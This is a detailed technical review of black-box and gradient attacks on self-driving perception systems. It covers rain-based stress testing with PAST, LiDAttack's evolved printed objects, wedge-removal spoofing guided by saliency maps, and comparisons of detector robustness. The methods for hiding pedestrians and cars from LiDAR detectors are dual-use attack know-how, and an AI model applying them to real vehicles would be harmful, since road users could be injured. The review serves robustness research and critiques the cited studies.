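### Attacking the estimate instead of the situation

In all these tests, the agent tried to cause a collision in the simulator. Perception Adaptive Stress Testing (PAST), the version by Delecki and colleagues, leaves the traffic unchanged and causes errors in the car's perception of it. Each test uses a recorded nuScenes scene, so every vehicle follows its recorded path regardless of the software's output.

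At each step, the agent picks a seed, and a disturbance model uses it to change the next point cloud. The cloud then passes through the detector PointPillars, the tracker AB3DMOT and the predictor CoverNet. A tracking error above 2 m, a lost track or a prediction error above 15 m counts as a failure. Because the tracker uses information from earlier scans, a disturbance that has no effect in one run may cause a failure in another.

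The rewards are:

- the log-probability of the disturbance at each step before a failure,
- 0 on reaching a failure,
- a large fixed penalty if the scene ends without one.

MCTS with progressive widening searches for the best sequence of seeds. In the formula, each action is a seed, and the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. The relevant probability is that of the disturbance the seed produces, since all seeds are equally likely.

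This reward does not include a miss distance, so a run in which the tracking error reaches 1.9 m receives the same penalty as one in which it stays at 10 cm. Until the search finds its first failure, it can only learn which disturbances are likely, not which ones come close to causing harm. Including the largest tracking error so far in the penalty would be a simple way to supply that information.

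PAST also uses neither of the remedies that Corso and colleagues proposed. Repetition is less of a problem because PAST returns one failure per scene and the scenes differ. But it can still return unavoidable failures. If rain removes nearly every point on a distant vehicle, no detector could find it from that scan, just as no driver could prevent a pedestrian from walking into a stopped car. Excluding vehicles on which the system already failed without rain doesn't rule out such cases.

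### Fifteen points on one vehicle

Delecki and colleagues first applied PAST to a single vehicle that was turning left and gradually leaving the test car's view. The disturbance could only remove points inside the vehicle's box, each with a probability of 0.1. The best sequence removed nothing until the third time step, when it removed 15 points from the front of the vehicle. The detector still returned a box, but its heading was wrong by almost 180 degrees. CoverNet then predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction.

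A test of the detector alone might have missed this failure, because under nuScenes' centre-distance rule a box in the right place can count as correct even if it faces backwards.

Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), which removes the points that matter most to the network, removed 112 points in total, including some at every time step. The detector never found the vehicle, so there was no track and no predicted path. Each additional lost point divides the likelihood by nine, so over the same points and scans, the 97 extra removals make ISO's sequence 9⁹⁷ times less likely, a difference of about 213 nats in log-likelihood.

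This comparison favours PAST, because ISO handles each scan as a separate problem and nothing in it stops the disturbance of later scans. A fairer test would have ISO disturb a single scan and end as soon as the predicted path was wrong.

The example also does little to distinguish likely failures from small ones, because the two coincide when every point has the same chance of vanishing and the sequences are equally long. It does show the benefit of searching over time, since a tester who attacks every scan can overlook a failure that needs only one badly timed disturbance.

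### A simulation of rain

For the larger experiment, Delecki and colleagues replaced the removal model with software that Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. LISA takes a scan from dry weather and processes each point separately:

1. It calculates the strength of the object's echo in the rain. For an object at distance R with reflectivity r, this is r·e^(−2aR)/R², where a measures how strongly the rain weakens the beam. The factor of 2 is there because the light passes through the rain twice.
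2. It places large drops at random in the beam and finds the one with the strongest echo.
3. If neither echo reaches the sensor's detection limit, the point disappears. If the drop's echo is stronger than the object's, the point moves to the position of the drop. Otherwise the point stays on the object, with a small random error in its distance.

The raindrops are random, but much of the point loss follows directly from the rain rate. Kilic and colleagues checked their calculation against a published formula for light in rain, which predicts that rain of 40 mm per hour weakens an echo from 40 m by about 25%. With the maximum sensor range of 120 m they used for KITTI scans, a surface 40 m away needs a reflectivity of at least 10% to stay visible in dry air and 13% in this rain. At 80 m, the threshold rises from 40% to about 71%. Every point below the threshold disappears unless a drop produces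 a detectable echo in its place. Points on the same dark, distant car therefore tend to vanish together, whereas in the single-vehicle example each point vanished independently.

### Rain in 123 scenes

Delecki and colleagues ran PAST on all 123 clear-weather scenes in the nuScenes validation set. The search could choose rain rates of 20, 30 or 40 mm per hour in the heavy-rain test and 5, 10 or 15 mm per hour in the light-rain test. They also ran a light-rain test that counted only prediction failures. In these tests, a prediction failed only if CoverNet's five most confident paths all ended more than 15 m from the true endpoint.

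They compared PAST with ISO and with a random search, which tried the same number of sequences and kept the most likely failure. The table gives the average disturbance in the failures each method found. The column for points removed from the vehicle reproduces the published numbers, and the paper's heading for that column has a percentage sign.

| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the vehicle, as published | Points changed in the whole cloud | Observations up to the failure |
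|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 69.1% | 8.1 | 0.11% | 5.75 |
| Random, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.0468 | 3.94% | 12.2 |
| PAST, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.0406 | 4.10% | 7.54 |
| Random, light rain | 22.1% | 0.0308 | 3.54% | 13.9 |
| PAST, light rain | 31.7% | 0.0271 | 4.00% | 8.63 |
| Random, prediction only | 21.9% | 0.0518 | 3.19% | 16.5 |
| PAST, prediction only | 29.3% | 0.0770 | 3.41% | 9.46 |

ISO found no prediction failures. When both tracking and prediction failures counted, the methods found only tracking failures. Poor detections usually broke the track before the predictor could make an error large enough to count as a failure.

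The column for the vehicle's points probably mixes fractions and percentages. If the heavy-rain value for PAST were 0.0406%, a vehicle with 100 points would lose a point in only about one case in 25, which could hardly explain so many lost tracks. Read as a fraction, 0.0406 is 4.06%, almost the same as the 4.10% of points changed in the whole cloud, as one would expect from rain, which falls on the whole scene. ISO's 8.1 must be a percentage because it is greater than 1.

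With this correction, ISO removed about twice as large a share of the vehicle's points as PAST did in heavy rain and three times as large a share in light rain. With the published numbers, the factor would be 200 or more. ISO's row has another error. The paper gives the share of the whole cloud that ISO removed as 0.11 ± 0.20 and calls 0.20 a standard error, but the standard error of values that can't be negative is never larger than their mean.

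Delecki and colleagues conclude that PAST finds failures with smaller disturbances than the other methods. PAST did disturb the affected vehicle less than ISO did, but it changed about 37 times as many points across the whole scan. The differences between PAST and random search on the vehicle are within the margins of error. In the prediction test, PAST removed more of the vehicle's points on average.

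PAST's higher failure rate is more convincing. In heavy rain, PAST found failures in 63 scenes and random search in about 31. In the prediction test, PAST led by only about nine scenes, which could be partly luck. Random search took 60 minutes per scene on average, compared with 90 for PAST and 200 for ISO. In the time PAST took, random search could have tried 50% more sequences, though this would probably not have doubled the number of scenes in which it found a failure.

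The reward doesn't fully explain this lead. It can help PAST replace one failure with a more likely one, and Delecki and colleagues show that PAST's prediction failures were more likely than those of random search. But the failure rate depends on finding a first failure in each scene, and until then the reward doesn't show which runs came close to failing. The more likely disturbances may also happen to be harmful, or the software may guide the search in a way that isn't in the published formula. Reporting how many runs each method needed to find its first failure would help to settle this.

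In one of the prediction failures, the test car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left started to drive straight ahead. In the simulated rain, the vehicle's detected boxes seemed to turn right, and CoverNet predicted that it would cut in front of the test car. A car that acted on this prediction might brake hard unnecessarily.

### Likely, typical and worst-case failures

ISO found failures in more scenes than PAST, which is a reason to prefer it for testing whether any removal of points can break the tracker. Delecki and colleagues argue that ISO's removals are unlikely to occur in the real world. This is plausible, because rain doesn't selectively remove the points a network relies on most. But they did not calculate how likely ISO's disturbances were under the rain model, so it is unknown how much less likely they were than PAST's.

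PAST maximises the likelihood of one exact sequence, which may not represent a common kind of failure. If a vehicle has 100 LiDAR points and each vanishes independently with probability 0.1, the most likely single outcome is that none vanishes, but this happens in only about one scan in 38,000. Exactly ten points vanish in 13% of scans, because although any particular set of ten is 3.5 billion times less likely to vanish than no points at all, there are 17 trillion such sets. A failure that thousands of different removals can cause may therefore occur far more often than the single most likely failure sequence.

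The 15 lost points would be an average loss for one scan if the vehicle had 150 points, but the undisturbed scans beforehand would be unusual. If the sequence consisted of two complete scans and a third with exactly 15 points missing, and the vehicle had the same number of points in each, random draws would produce it at most about once in 600 million attempts. A tree search needs far fewer attempts because it can keep a good first step. Even so, a limit of 2,000 runs seems low for such a result, and the demonstration may have generated its removals in another way.

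PAST also treats the disturbances at different steps as independent, which can reverse the ranking of failures. Suppose one failure requires four particular points to be missing from a single scan, and a longer one requires two particular points to be missing from three scans in a row. If each loss has an independent probability of 0.1, the four-point failure has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the longer failure has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Now suppose a point that has vanished stays missing in the next scan with probability 0.9, as it might behind a drop on the sensor's cover. The longer failure then has a probability of (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9)², or about 0.0066, which makes it about 66 times more likely than the four-point failure instead of 100 times less likely.

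The rain rate raises the same problem. Delecki and colleagues do not say whether the search must keep one rate throughout a scene. If it can choose a new rate at each step, the rain can jump from 20 to 40 mm per hour and back within a fraction of a second, which real rain doesn't do. They also give no probabilities for the rain rates, so a failure's likelihood doesn't reflect how often such rain falls. An MDP can represent lasting conditions if its state includes the current rain rate and the points already missing, so that the probability of each new disturbance depends on them.

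Combining different kinds of disturbance can also make the ranking of failures depend on the unit of length. The loss of a point has a probability, but an error in its distance has a probability density, whose value changes with the unit. If PAST's likelihood includes both, expressing distances in centimetres instead of metres lowers the score by 4.6 nats for every point that remains. Two failures with different numbers of lost points could then swap places, even though the rain is the same.

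The choice of rain model matters even more. Kilic and colleagues used three rain models to test how well PointPillars detects cars in KITTI's easiest category. Its average precision was 83.1 out of 100 in dry weather. It fell to 82.0 with a model based on work by Bijelic and colleagues, to 41.4 with LISA and to 18.8 with a model by Goodin and colleagues. A search for likely failures could therefore find almost none or a great many, depending on the rain model.

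Kilic and colleagues argue on physical grounds that LISA is the most accurate of the three. They also showed that training with LISA's simulated rain improved three detectors on real rainy scans from the Waymo dataset. Before this training, however, the detectors lost 28 to 32 points of average precision in LISA's rain and only 16 to 22 in the real rain. The simulated rain may have been heavier. Its rainfall rates were drawn from an exponential distribution, and if the published setting of 0.05 is that distribution's rate parameter, the mean was 20 mm per hour. Checking LISA's accuracy directly would require recordings of the same scene in dry and wet weather, which they did not have.

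PointPillars also degraded more in LISA's rain than the other detectors in the KITTI test. PV-RCNN, which combines a grid of small cubes with individual points, fell only from 89.3 to 76.6. A chain with a different detector may therefore have much lower failure rates than those Delecki and colleagues report. They named systems that learn detection and prediction together as the next target, partly to find out whether these tolerate rain better than separate modules.

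### A later search without a weather model

*ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023) also looks for likely failures, but in simulated cars that steer directly from camera images. To avoid a long search, it first records how the car drives under normal conditions. It then applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, to these recordings to identify situations in which the car's decisions seem uncertain. It applies small disturbances only in those situations.

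Sharif and Marijan report that collisions rose by 35% with vehicles, 48% with pedestrians and 23% with other objects, while departures from the road rose by 50%. In their method, "likely" describes situations in which the car is prone to make a mistake once something disturbs it, whereas PAST ranks the disturbances by how probable they are under a model of the weather. A car could be very uncertain in a situation that almost never occurs, so these results help to locate weaknesses but don't show how often those weaknesses would matter on the road.

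## Black-box search against full-scene detectors, 2022 to 2026

When Delecki and colleagues searched for tracker failures in simulated rain, runs in which the tracker almost failed did nothing to guide the search. Detectors provide better guidance because they give every box a confidence score, which a black-box search can lower step by step until the object disappears from the output. Since 2022, several groups have used this approach to search for failures in detectors that process whole camera images or whole LiDAR scans.

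### Many boxes for one object

A classifier gives one answer for each input, and an attack succeeds when that answer changes. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes per object. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-confidence box, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

Suppose a detector reports only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, and it proposes three for a cyclist, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Non-maximum suppression keeps the first and deletes the other two. If an attack reduces the first to 0.2, the second survives and the detector still finds the cyclist. The attack has to reduce all three to 0.5 or below, but a black-box attacker can't see the second box until the first box's confidence drops below the second's. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou,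 2026) gives clutter, occlusion and the thinning of points with distance as further reasons why results for isolated objects may not hold in a full scene.

KITTI counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least 0.7 for cars, or 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. This helps the attacker, because an attack on a car only has to shift or stretch the predicted box until the overlap falls below 0.7. Most studies report average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, across all confidence levels. Mean average precision (mAP) is its average over the classes. On KITTI, a fall in either score can therefore come from missed objects, misplaced boxes or detections of objects that aren't there.

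When an attack removes a correct box, another correct box can replace it. Liang and colleagues addressed this problem in two 2022 searches for camera images. Their Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack randomly changes rectangular patches, concentrating on contours and other places where white-box attacks had put most of their changes. It works on several patches at once to save queries. Their large-scale multi-objective method uses a genetic algorithm to reduce the number of correct boxes and increase the number of false ones, which can block the replacement. This search has more than two million values to set, so it works on random subsets of them and takes its first candidates from gradients computed on another detector.

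In *Butterfly Effect Attack* (2022), Doan, Yüksel and Cheng used a genetic algorithm to search for pixel changes that cause detection errors elsewhere in the image. The algorithm favours changes that are small, harmful and far from the affected object. Changes on the right of an image altered detections on the left. Transformer-based detectors, which relate every part of an image to every other part, were more susceptible than the single-stage detector YOLOv5.

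In *A Black-box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors that merge images from several cameras into a view of the surroundings from above. They searched for the most harmful settings of geometric transformation, colour shift and motion blur applied to the images. PolarFormer was the most robust, while the precision of BEVDet fell to zero. Like the search over camera positions in *SADA*, this search has few settings to explore, and an engineer can recognise the cause of each failure.

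### How LiDAttack evolves a set of points

*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a few extra LiDAR points that make a detector miss or mislabel a car, pedestrian or cyclist. The points must lie within 20 cm of the target, and together they form the shape of a small object that someone could print and place there. The search combines a genetic algorithm with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck on one that small changes can't improve.

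1. *Initialisation.* Create 20 candidates, each with a fixed number of points (5, 10, 20 or 40) at small random distances from the target's own points.
2. *Scan.* Build a solid shape from each candidate and calculate where a LiDAR's beams would hit it.
3. *Fitness.* Add the resulting points to the scene, run the detector and score the candidate.
4. *Selection.* Draw parents with a probability proportional to their scores.
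5. *Crossover.* Exchange parts of two parents.
6. *Mutation.* Change parts of the children at random.
7. *Update.* Combine the best parents with the best children.
8. *Annealing.* Try small random changes to the survivors, then return to step 2. Stop after 1,000 generations at the latest.

The scan in step 2 keeps the search from relying on points that no printed object could produce. A beam with elevation a and horizontal angle h points in the direction (cos a cos h, cos a sin h, sin a), and the program finds where it intersects the triangles on the object's surface. But the published algorithm records every triangle that a beam crosses, including those on the far side. A real beam stops at the first opaque surface, so the simulated object may return points that a real sensor would never record.

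Chen and colleagues write each coordinate as a 32-bit number and join the numbers into one string, the chromosome, for crossover and mutation. Ten points have 30 coordinates, or 960 bits. Crossover cuts two chromosomes at the same random place and swaps everything after the cut. Mutation flips several bits at once, and the effect depends heavily on which bits flip. For a coordinate of 10 m, flipping the last bit moves the point by about a micrometre, flipping the first changes the coordinate to −10 m, and flipping one of the bits in between doubles it to 20 m. The paper's pseudocode gives a gentler method, a weighted average of the two parents, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

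The fitness score depends on the detector's output. S is the detector's confidence, d₁ is the Chamfer distance between the added points and the target, and d₂ is the distance between the added points themselves. The weights α and β can differ between the second and third cases.

| Detector's output | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Target still recognised | 1 − S |
| Target not recognised | (1 − S) + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂) |
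| Target recognised as another class | S + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂) |

While the detector still recognises a cyclist, a candidate's score depends only on the detector's confidence. Lowering that confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4 and makes the candidate four times as likely to become a parent. Once a candidate hides the cyclist, its score also depends on compactness. With a remaining confidence of 0.1, distances of 0.25 and 1, and both weights at 0.5, it scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.55. The search therefore finds a failure first and then makes the object smaller and less conspicuous.

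Fitter candidates also change less often. A candidate with below-average fitness always undergoes crossover and mutates with probability 0.5. Above the average, both probabilities fall linearly with fitness and reach zero for the best candidate. If the average fitness is 0.4 and the best is 0.8, a candidate with fitness 0.6 has a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.25.

### The rule for accepting worse candidates

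In standard simulated annealing, a candidate that scores better always replaces the current one. A candidate that scores worse by Δ replaces it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T, the temperature, falls during the search. The search therefore explores widely at first and later accepts almost only improvements.

The acceptance rule printed by Chen and colleagues appears to have two errors. It reverses the sign of the score difference, so it always accepts worse candidates, and it multiplies by the temperature instead of dividing. The temperature starts at 300, falls by 2% per step and ends at 1.4. With the sign corrected, the chances of accepting a candidate that scores 0.1 worse are as follows.

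| Rule | At temperature 300 | At temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, divides by T | 99.97% | 93% |
| As printed, multiplies by T | about 1 in 10 trillion | 87% |

Annealing should make a search more selective as the temperature falls, but neither version does this. Under the standard rule, the temperatures are far too high for scores of around 1, so the search accepts almost every candidate throughout. Under the printed rule, the search becomes less selective as it cools. The code used in the experiments may differ from the paper, but the published description doesn't support the claim that annealing improves the result. A run without annealing would show whether the genetic algorithm alone performs as well.

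Lowering the annealing temperature from 300 to 1.4 takes 266 steps. If the program anneals all 20 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, one attack needs about 5.3 million queries, compared with 20,000 for the genetic algorithm alone. A tester with a copy of the detector could perhaps run that many, but an attacker who can only query a car's system could not.

### Success rates and printed objects

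Besides PointPillars, Chen and colleagues attacked PointRCNN, which processes raw points, and PV-RCNN++, which combines points with voxels. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against cars in the easiest category, which are close and almost fully visible.

| Detector | KITTI, 5 points | KITTI, 10 points | KITTI, 40 points | nuScenes, 5 points | nuScenes, 10 points | nuScenes, 40 points |
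|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 70% | 83% | 98% | 78% | 85% | 98% |
| PointPillars | 44% | 82% | 99% | 74% | 86% | 100% |
| PV-RCNN++ | 23% | 55% | 80% | 48% | 60% | 85% |

Objects with fewer LiDAR points were easier to hide. Attacks using five points succeeded against 58 to 95% of targets in KITTI's hardest category, depending on the detector and the class. The detectors misidentified 1 to 13% of objects before any attack, so such errors can explain only a small part of these rates. The attack was weaker on scans that Chen and colleagues recorded themselves, where ten points hid or relabelled 64% of pedestrians for PointRCNN, 47% for PointPillars and 32% for PV-RCNN++.

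An object small enough to escape notice may return fewer than 40 points. Chen and colleagues' percentages imply about 35,000 points per nuScenes scan. At that density, if the sensor's 32 beams are evenly spaced, a cube 20 cm wide returns about 19 points at 4 m and about three at 10 m. The digital results for 40 points are therefore weak evidence about a printed object of this size next to a distant car.

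The physical tests partly address a common objection that such attacks are conspicuous and don't work outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues printed objects no larger than 20 cm in any direction and placed them beside the target. Indoors, the printed object caused errors in 90% of cases for PointRCNN and PointPillars and in 75% for PV-RCNN++. The controls, a flowerpot and a plain box, caused errors in at most 15%, so the object's shape matters. All of these rates are multiples of 5%, so each could come from as few as 20 trials.

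In an outdoor test, a printed object stood next to a bicycle 6.7 m from the LiDAR. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time between 6.3 and 7.3 m, and more than 80% of the time within 6° to either side at a distance of 6.7 to 6.9 m. It succeeded less often closer to the bicycle, where the bicycle returns more points. A car at 36 km/h crosses the one-metre band between 6.3 and 7.3 m in a tenth of a second, which is one scan of a LiDAR that turns ten times per second. A tracker could keep following the bicycle through such a short gap in detection. The experiment shows that a printed object can fool a detector from a chosen spot, which is a smaller threat than an object that hides a cyclist throughout a car's approach.

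Chen and colleagues report that the object's volume is less than 0.1% of the target's. That fits a car, since a 20 cm cube is 0.008 m³ and a car's box is about 12 m³. A cyclist's box is about 1.8 m³, so a full cube would be 0.4% of it. Volume is a poor measure of stealth anyway, because a strange printed shape beside a bicycle is visible to anyone who looks.

Chen and colleagues also tested two defences. Randomly removing up to 1.7% of the scan's points hardly reduced the number of errors, because even at the 1.7% rate, an attack that adds ten points keeps all ten about 84% of the time. Adversarial training, which adds attacked scans with correct labels to the training data, worked better. When they attacked the retrained detectors, 8 to 38% of attacks succeeded, a drop of about 60 percentage points.

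### Explanations that narrow the search

LiDAttack starts from random points and uses an evolutionary search to find the ones that matter. Two later methods first work out which parts of the input the detector relies on, then search only there. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) does this for camera images with a tool called BlackCAtt. The tool looks for a minimal sufficient pixel set, a small set of pixels that still produces the detection when the rest of the image is masked. It hides parts of the image, ranks the pixels by their effect on the detection and keeps only as many of the top-ranked ones as it needs to preserve the detection.

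Such a set extended beyond the detector's own box in 62% of the images examined. A detector may, for example, recognise a cat partly by the sofa around it. A single change to the pixels outside the box, such as blur or noise, removed YOLO's detection in 3.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the pixels inside. Successful changes outside the box covered about 950 pixels on average, less than a third of the area needed inside it.

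These rates are low for pixels that supposedly cause the detection. One explanation is that an image can contain several sets of pixels that are each sufficient for a detection, so the detector can use another set after one is attacked. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, was much harder to disturb, with rates of 0.10% inside the box and 0.07% outside. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Butterfly Effect Attack* that transformers are more susceptible to distant changes, but that paper optimised its perturbations with a genetic algorithm, whereas this test applied a single blur.

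BlackCAtt therefore goes on to search, in one of two ways. The first tries changing the pixels outside the box, those inside and the whole set, then reduces the strength and area of whichever change succeeded. The second places a smooth Gaussian bump of noise at each of the most important spots, much as Wicker and colleagues centred their search on SIFT keypoints. Both need only the label and the box. If confidence scores are available, BlackCAtt can also guide other attacks. It cut the share of values that Square Attack changes from 98.7% to 7.2%, with a similar success rate, but Square Attack doesn't try to limit the number of changes, so it is easy to beat on this measure. The images were everyday photographs from the COCO collection, each with a single detection, so the results may not apply to crowded streets.

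You et al. applied the same idea to LiDAR using Integrated Gradients, a technique that moves an input in small steps from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up the gradients along the way. In their version, a car's points start at a corner of the region around the car and reach their true positions after 25 steps. The sum shows how much each point contributes to the detection. They mapped these values onto a 64 × 32 grid and added up the grids from many scenes to get one map for all cars. The edges of the car contribute most to the detection, and some cells near the middle count against it.

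The attack divides the target into wedges one degree wide, as seen from the sensor, and ranks them by the map. It then deletes the points in the top-ranked wedges or shifts them along their beams. You et al. compared this with digital imitations of the attacks by Cao et al. and Sato et al., which act on the middle of the target. With 20 wedges, the guided attack hid 96.6% of cars 5 to 8 m away in nuScenes, compared with 73.5% and 78.3% for the two imitations. With three wedges, it hid 97% of KITTI's pedestrians, compared with about 74% for both imitations.

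Some of that advantage may come from attacking the edges instead of the middle. A comparison with a plain "edges first" rule would show how much the gradients add. The guided attack also beat random selection, which is a fairer baseline. Random selection had to treat all 50 wedges of the surrounding region to hide every car from PointPillars on KITTI, while guided selection needed 30.

You et al. describe the attacker as having no access to the victim's internals, but building the map requires a detector's gradients, so the black-box claim depends on the map transferring between detectors. A map computed on PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, a voxel-based detector, compared with 88.1% for a map computed on SECOND itself. This suggests that the map reflects features of cars more than features of a particular network. However, the test used 30 wedges, which removed so much of the car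 that even a mediocre map might do well.

All of these experiments used recorded data, but You et al. simulated aiming errors measured on real spoofing equipment, and the success rate stayed above 94%. They also applied the removal rates that Sato et al. had measured at different driving speeds. At 50 km/h, using the map to choose three wedges hid 92.7% of pedestrians, compared with 67.4% without the map. It is still unclear whether equipment that clears one continuous sector could also clear separate wedges at the edges of a car.

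Neither defence they examined offers much protection. The first looks for "shadows", empty areas behind objects that the scan no longer shows. In their own implementation, it raised false alarms in 61% of 7,481 ordinary KITTI scenes, because sparse background looks similar to a shadow. The second discards wedges of the scan at random. Discarding 10 of 30 wedges reduced the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 59.1%. But You and colleagues had found that deleting points works as well as shifting them, so deleting the shifted points should not protect the car. The lower success rate makes sense only if the discarded wedges were left unattacked, in which case the test measured the effect of a smaller attack rather than of the defence.

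### Damage without a search

A successful attack can mean that the detector is weak or that the search was strong. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) tried to separate these explanations by perturbing objects according to fixed rules, with no feedback from the detector. Their scale runs from level 0 (unchanged data) to level 6 (any attack tailored to a detector's weaknesses), and they carried out only levels 1 to 5.

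| Level | Change to each detected object |
|---|---|
| 1 | Shift random points in random directions |
| 2 | Shift random points towards the centre |
| 3 | Shift the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | Add or remove points at random |
| 5 | Add or remove points at the outside |

They applied each of these five levels to a quarter or half of every object's points and tested six detectors on KITTI, including PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN and SECOND. Level 1 had almost no effect. With half of the points changed, the detectors kept about 75% of their mAP at level 2 and less than half at level 5. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, which first propose regions and then refine them, tended to keep the most, but a detector's design had no clear relation to its robustness.

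The levels also differ in how far a point could move. At level 1, it could move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 5 cm for a car. At levels 2 and 3, it could move all the way to the centre. The fall between levels 1 and 2 may therefore reflect the length of the shifts more than their direction. With a quarter of the points changed, the results no longer followed the order of the levels, and three of the detectors did better at level 5 than at level 4.

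Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari argue that the detectors should cope because a person can still recognise the objects. This looks plausible in their pictures of the perturbed scans, but half of an object's points is a large change. The more useful result comes from the random levels, where adding points at random positions inside the box did more harm than removing random points. This agrees with Wicker and Kwiatkowska's earlier finding that PointNet resisted random removal. An attacker who can inject many points may therefore not need to place them precisely. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari discuss countermeasures but did not test any.

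### Gradient attacks and LiDAttack on the same detectors

Gradient attacks on full scenes shift, remove or add points, as those on single objects do. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) combines them with LiDAttack in one testing tool. The detector runs as a separate service that provides a description of the model, its output and its gradients on request, so testers do not have to rebuild each attack for each detector. Black-box attacks do not request the gradients.

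To shift points, the tool takes 40 small steps that raise the detector's error, while keeping every point within a set distance of its original position. To remove points, it deletes the ones with the largest gradients, over ten rounds. To add points, it places 300 new ones at sensitive locations and moves only those. Gkillas and colleagues tested these attacks on SECOND and PointPillars. The table shows how much of its original mAP each detector kept on KITTI.

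| Attack | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Shift points by up to 5 cm | 90.9% | 33.0% |
| Shift points by up to 10 cm | 65.5% | 10.6% |
| Remove 0.5% of points | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Remove 1.5% of points | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| Add 300 points, moved by up to 0.5 m | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Add 300 points, moved by up to 0.7 m | 71.1% | 76.8% |
| LiDAttack, 20 points per target | 74.6% | – |

LiDAttack shows that black-box search can do serious damage with a modest number of queries. With at most 1,000 queries per target and no gradients, it damaged SECOND nearly as much as some of the gradient attacks that add points. The point budgets are hard to compare, though, since 20 points for each of 15 targets would also come to 300.

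White-box attacks don't necessarily give an upper bound on the risk, although Gkillas and colleagues treat them as one. Gradients make a search more efficient, but they don't guarantee that it finds the worst case. In their results, the attack did less damage with a limit of 0.7 m than with 0.5 m. A perfect search would have done at least as much, because every arrangement of points that is possible with the 0.5 m limit is also possible with the 0.7 m limit.

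Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, came to a very different conclusion about LiDAttack. They compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. PointPillars and PillarNeSt use columns, and the other two use voxels. Three of the white-box attacks lower the detector's confidence, which they calculate as the square root of the class probability times the estimated overlap. A fourth suppresses the internal features that contribute most to the detection. The table shows the relative loss of average precision for cars in nuScenes.

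| Attack | PointPillars | PillarNeSt | CenterPoint | FocalFormer3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift points | 10.0% | 20.2% | 65.5% | 38.9% |
| Remove points | 25.9% | 24.6% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| Add points | 85.4% | 32.2% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Suppress features | 8.6% | 8.0% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| LiDAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.1% | 0.3% |

LiDAttack reduced the four detectors' performance on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by at most 2.6%, whereas shifting points reduced CenterPoint's by 85.8%. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that current detectors withstand black-box attacks. That conclusion rests on one attack, which is weak evidence, and it conflicts with both of the other studies.

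The results conflict most for PointPillars on nuScenes, where Chen and colleagues reported success against 86% of easily visible cars with ten points. The difference in measures can't explain the conflict, because if an attack hid 86% of all cars, the detector would find at most 14% and its average precision would be very low. Chandorkar and colleagues may have attacked fewer objects per scan, allowed fewer queries or used a weaker implementation, and they trained their own PointPillars. Running the original program on their detector would resolve the conflict. Until someone does, the 25% loss that Gkillas and colleagues measured is the most useful figure, because it comes from a separate team with a stated query limit.

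The two studies from 2026 also reached opposite results about which design is more robust. Chandorkar and colleagues found that column-based detectors resist shifted points better than voxel-based ones. They suggest that strong voxel-based detectors memorise typical shapes and point densities. Gkillas and colleagues found the reverse. Shifts of up to 10 cm reduced mAP by 89% for PointPillars, which uses columns, and by 35% for SECOND, which uses voxels. The datasets, the attacks and the voxel-based detectors all differ, so neither ranking holds for the designs in general. In both studies, higher accuracy on ordinary data did not reliably make detectors more robust. FocalFormer3D, the most accurate of the four on unperturbed nuScenes scans, lost more than a third of its precision on cars when points were shifted.

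Detectors also got some of the boxes wrong for objects they still found under attack. Chandorkar and colleagues measured errors in position, size and heading for such objects in nuScenes, and heading was affected most. When the attack removed points, FocalFormer3D missed comparatively few objects but gave many of those it found a badly wrong heading. Average precision on nuScenes doesn't account for heading errors, although a reversed heading was enough to mislead the path predictor in Delecki and colleagues' example.

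## Whether a detection error becomes a driving error, 2021 to 2026

A box with a reversed heading matters on the road only if it changes how the self-driving car moves. Most searches for perception failures check only the detector's output, and the rain tests by Delecki and colleagues went only as far as the predicted path. Since 2021, several teams have extended such tests to the car's planned path or to a whole simulated drive.

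### Recorded scans and closed loops

In a test on recorded data, the software's output has no effect on its next input, because the recording follows the original car's path. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the software's commands and computes the next scan or image from the new position. The same error can turn out to be harmless or much worse in a closed-loop test.

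A detection error is often harmless because the tracker keeps estimating an object's position when the detector misses it. Suppose a LiDAR makes ten scans per second and the detector misses a car ahead that is braking at 6 m/s². The tracker assumes that the car keeps its speed, so after one missed scan its estimate is only 3 cm off, and the next detection corrects it. After a full second without a detection, the estimate is 3 m off, and some trackers then delete the object. A test that scores each scan separately gives ten scattered misses the same score as ten in a row, but only the ten in a row are dangerous. The simulated laser attacks in ATLAS last about three seconds, long enough for such a tracker to delete the object.

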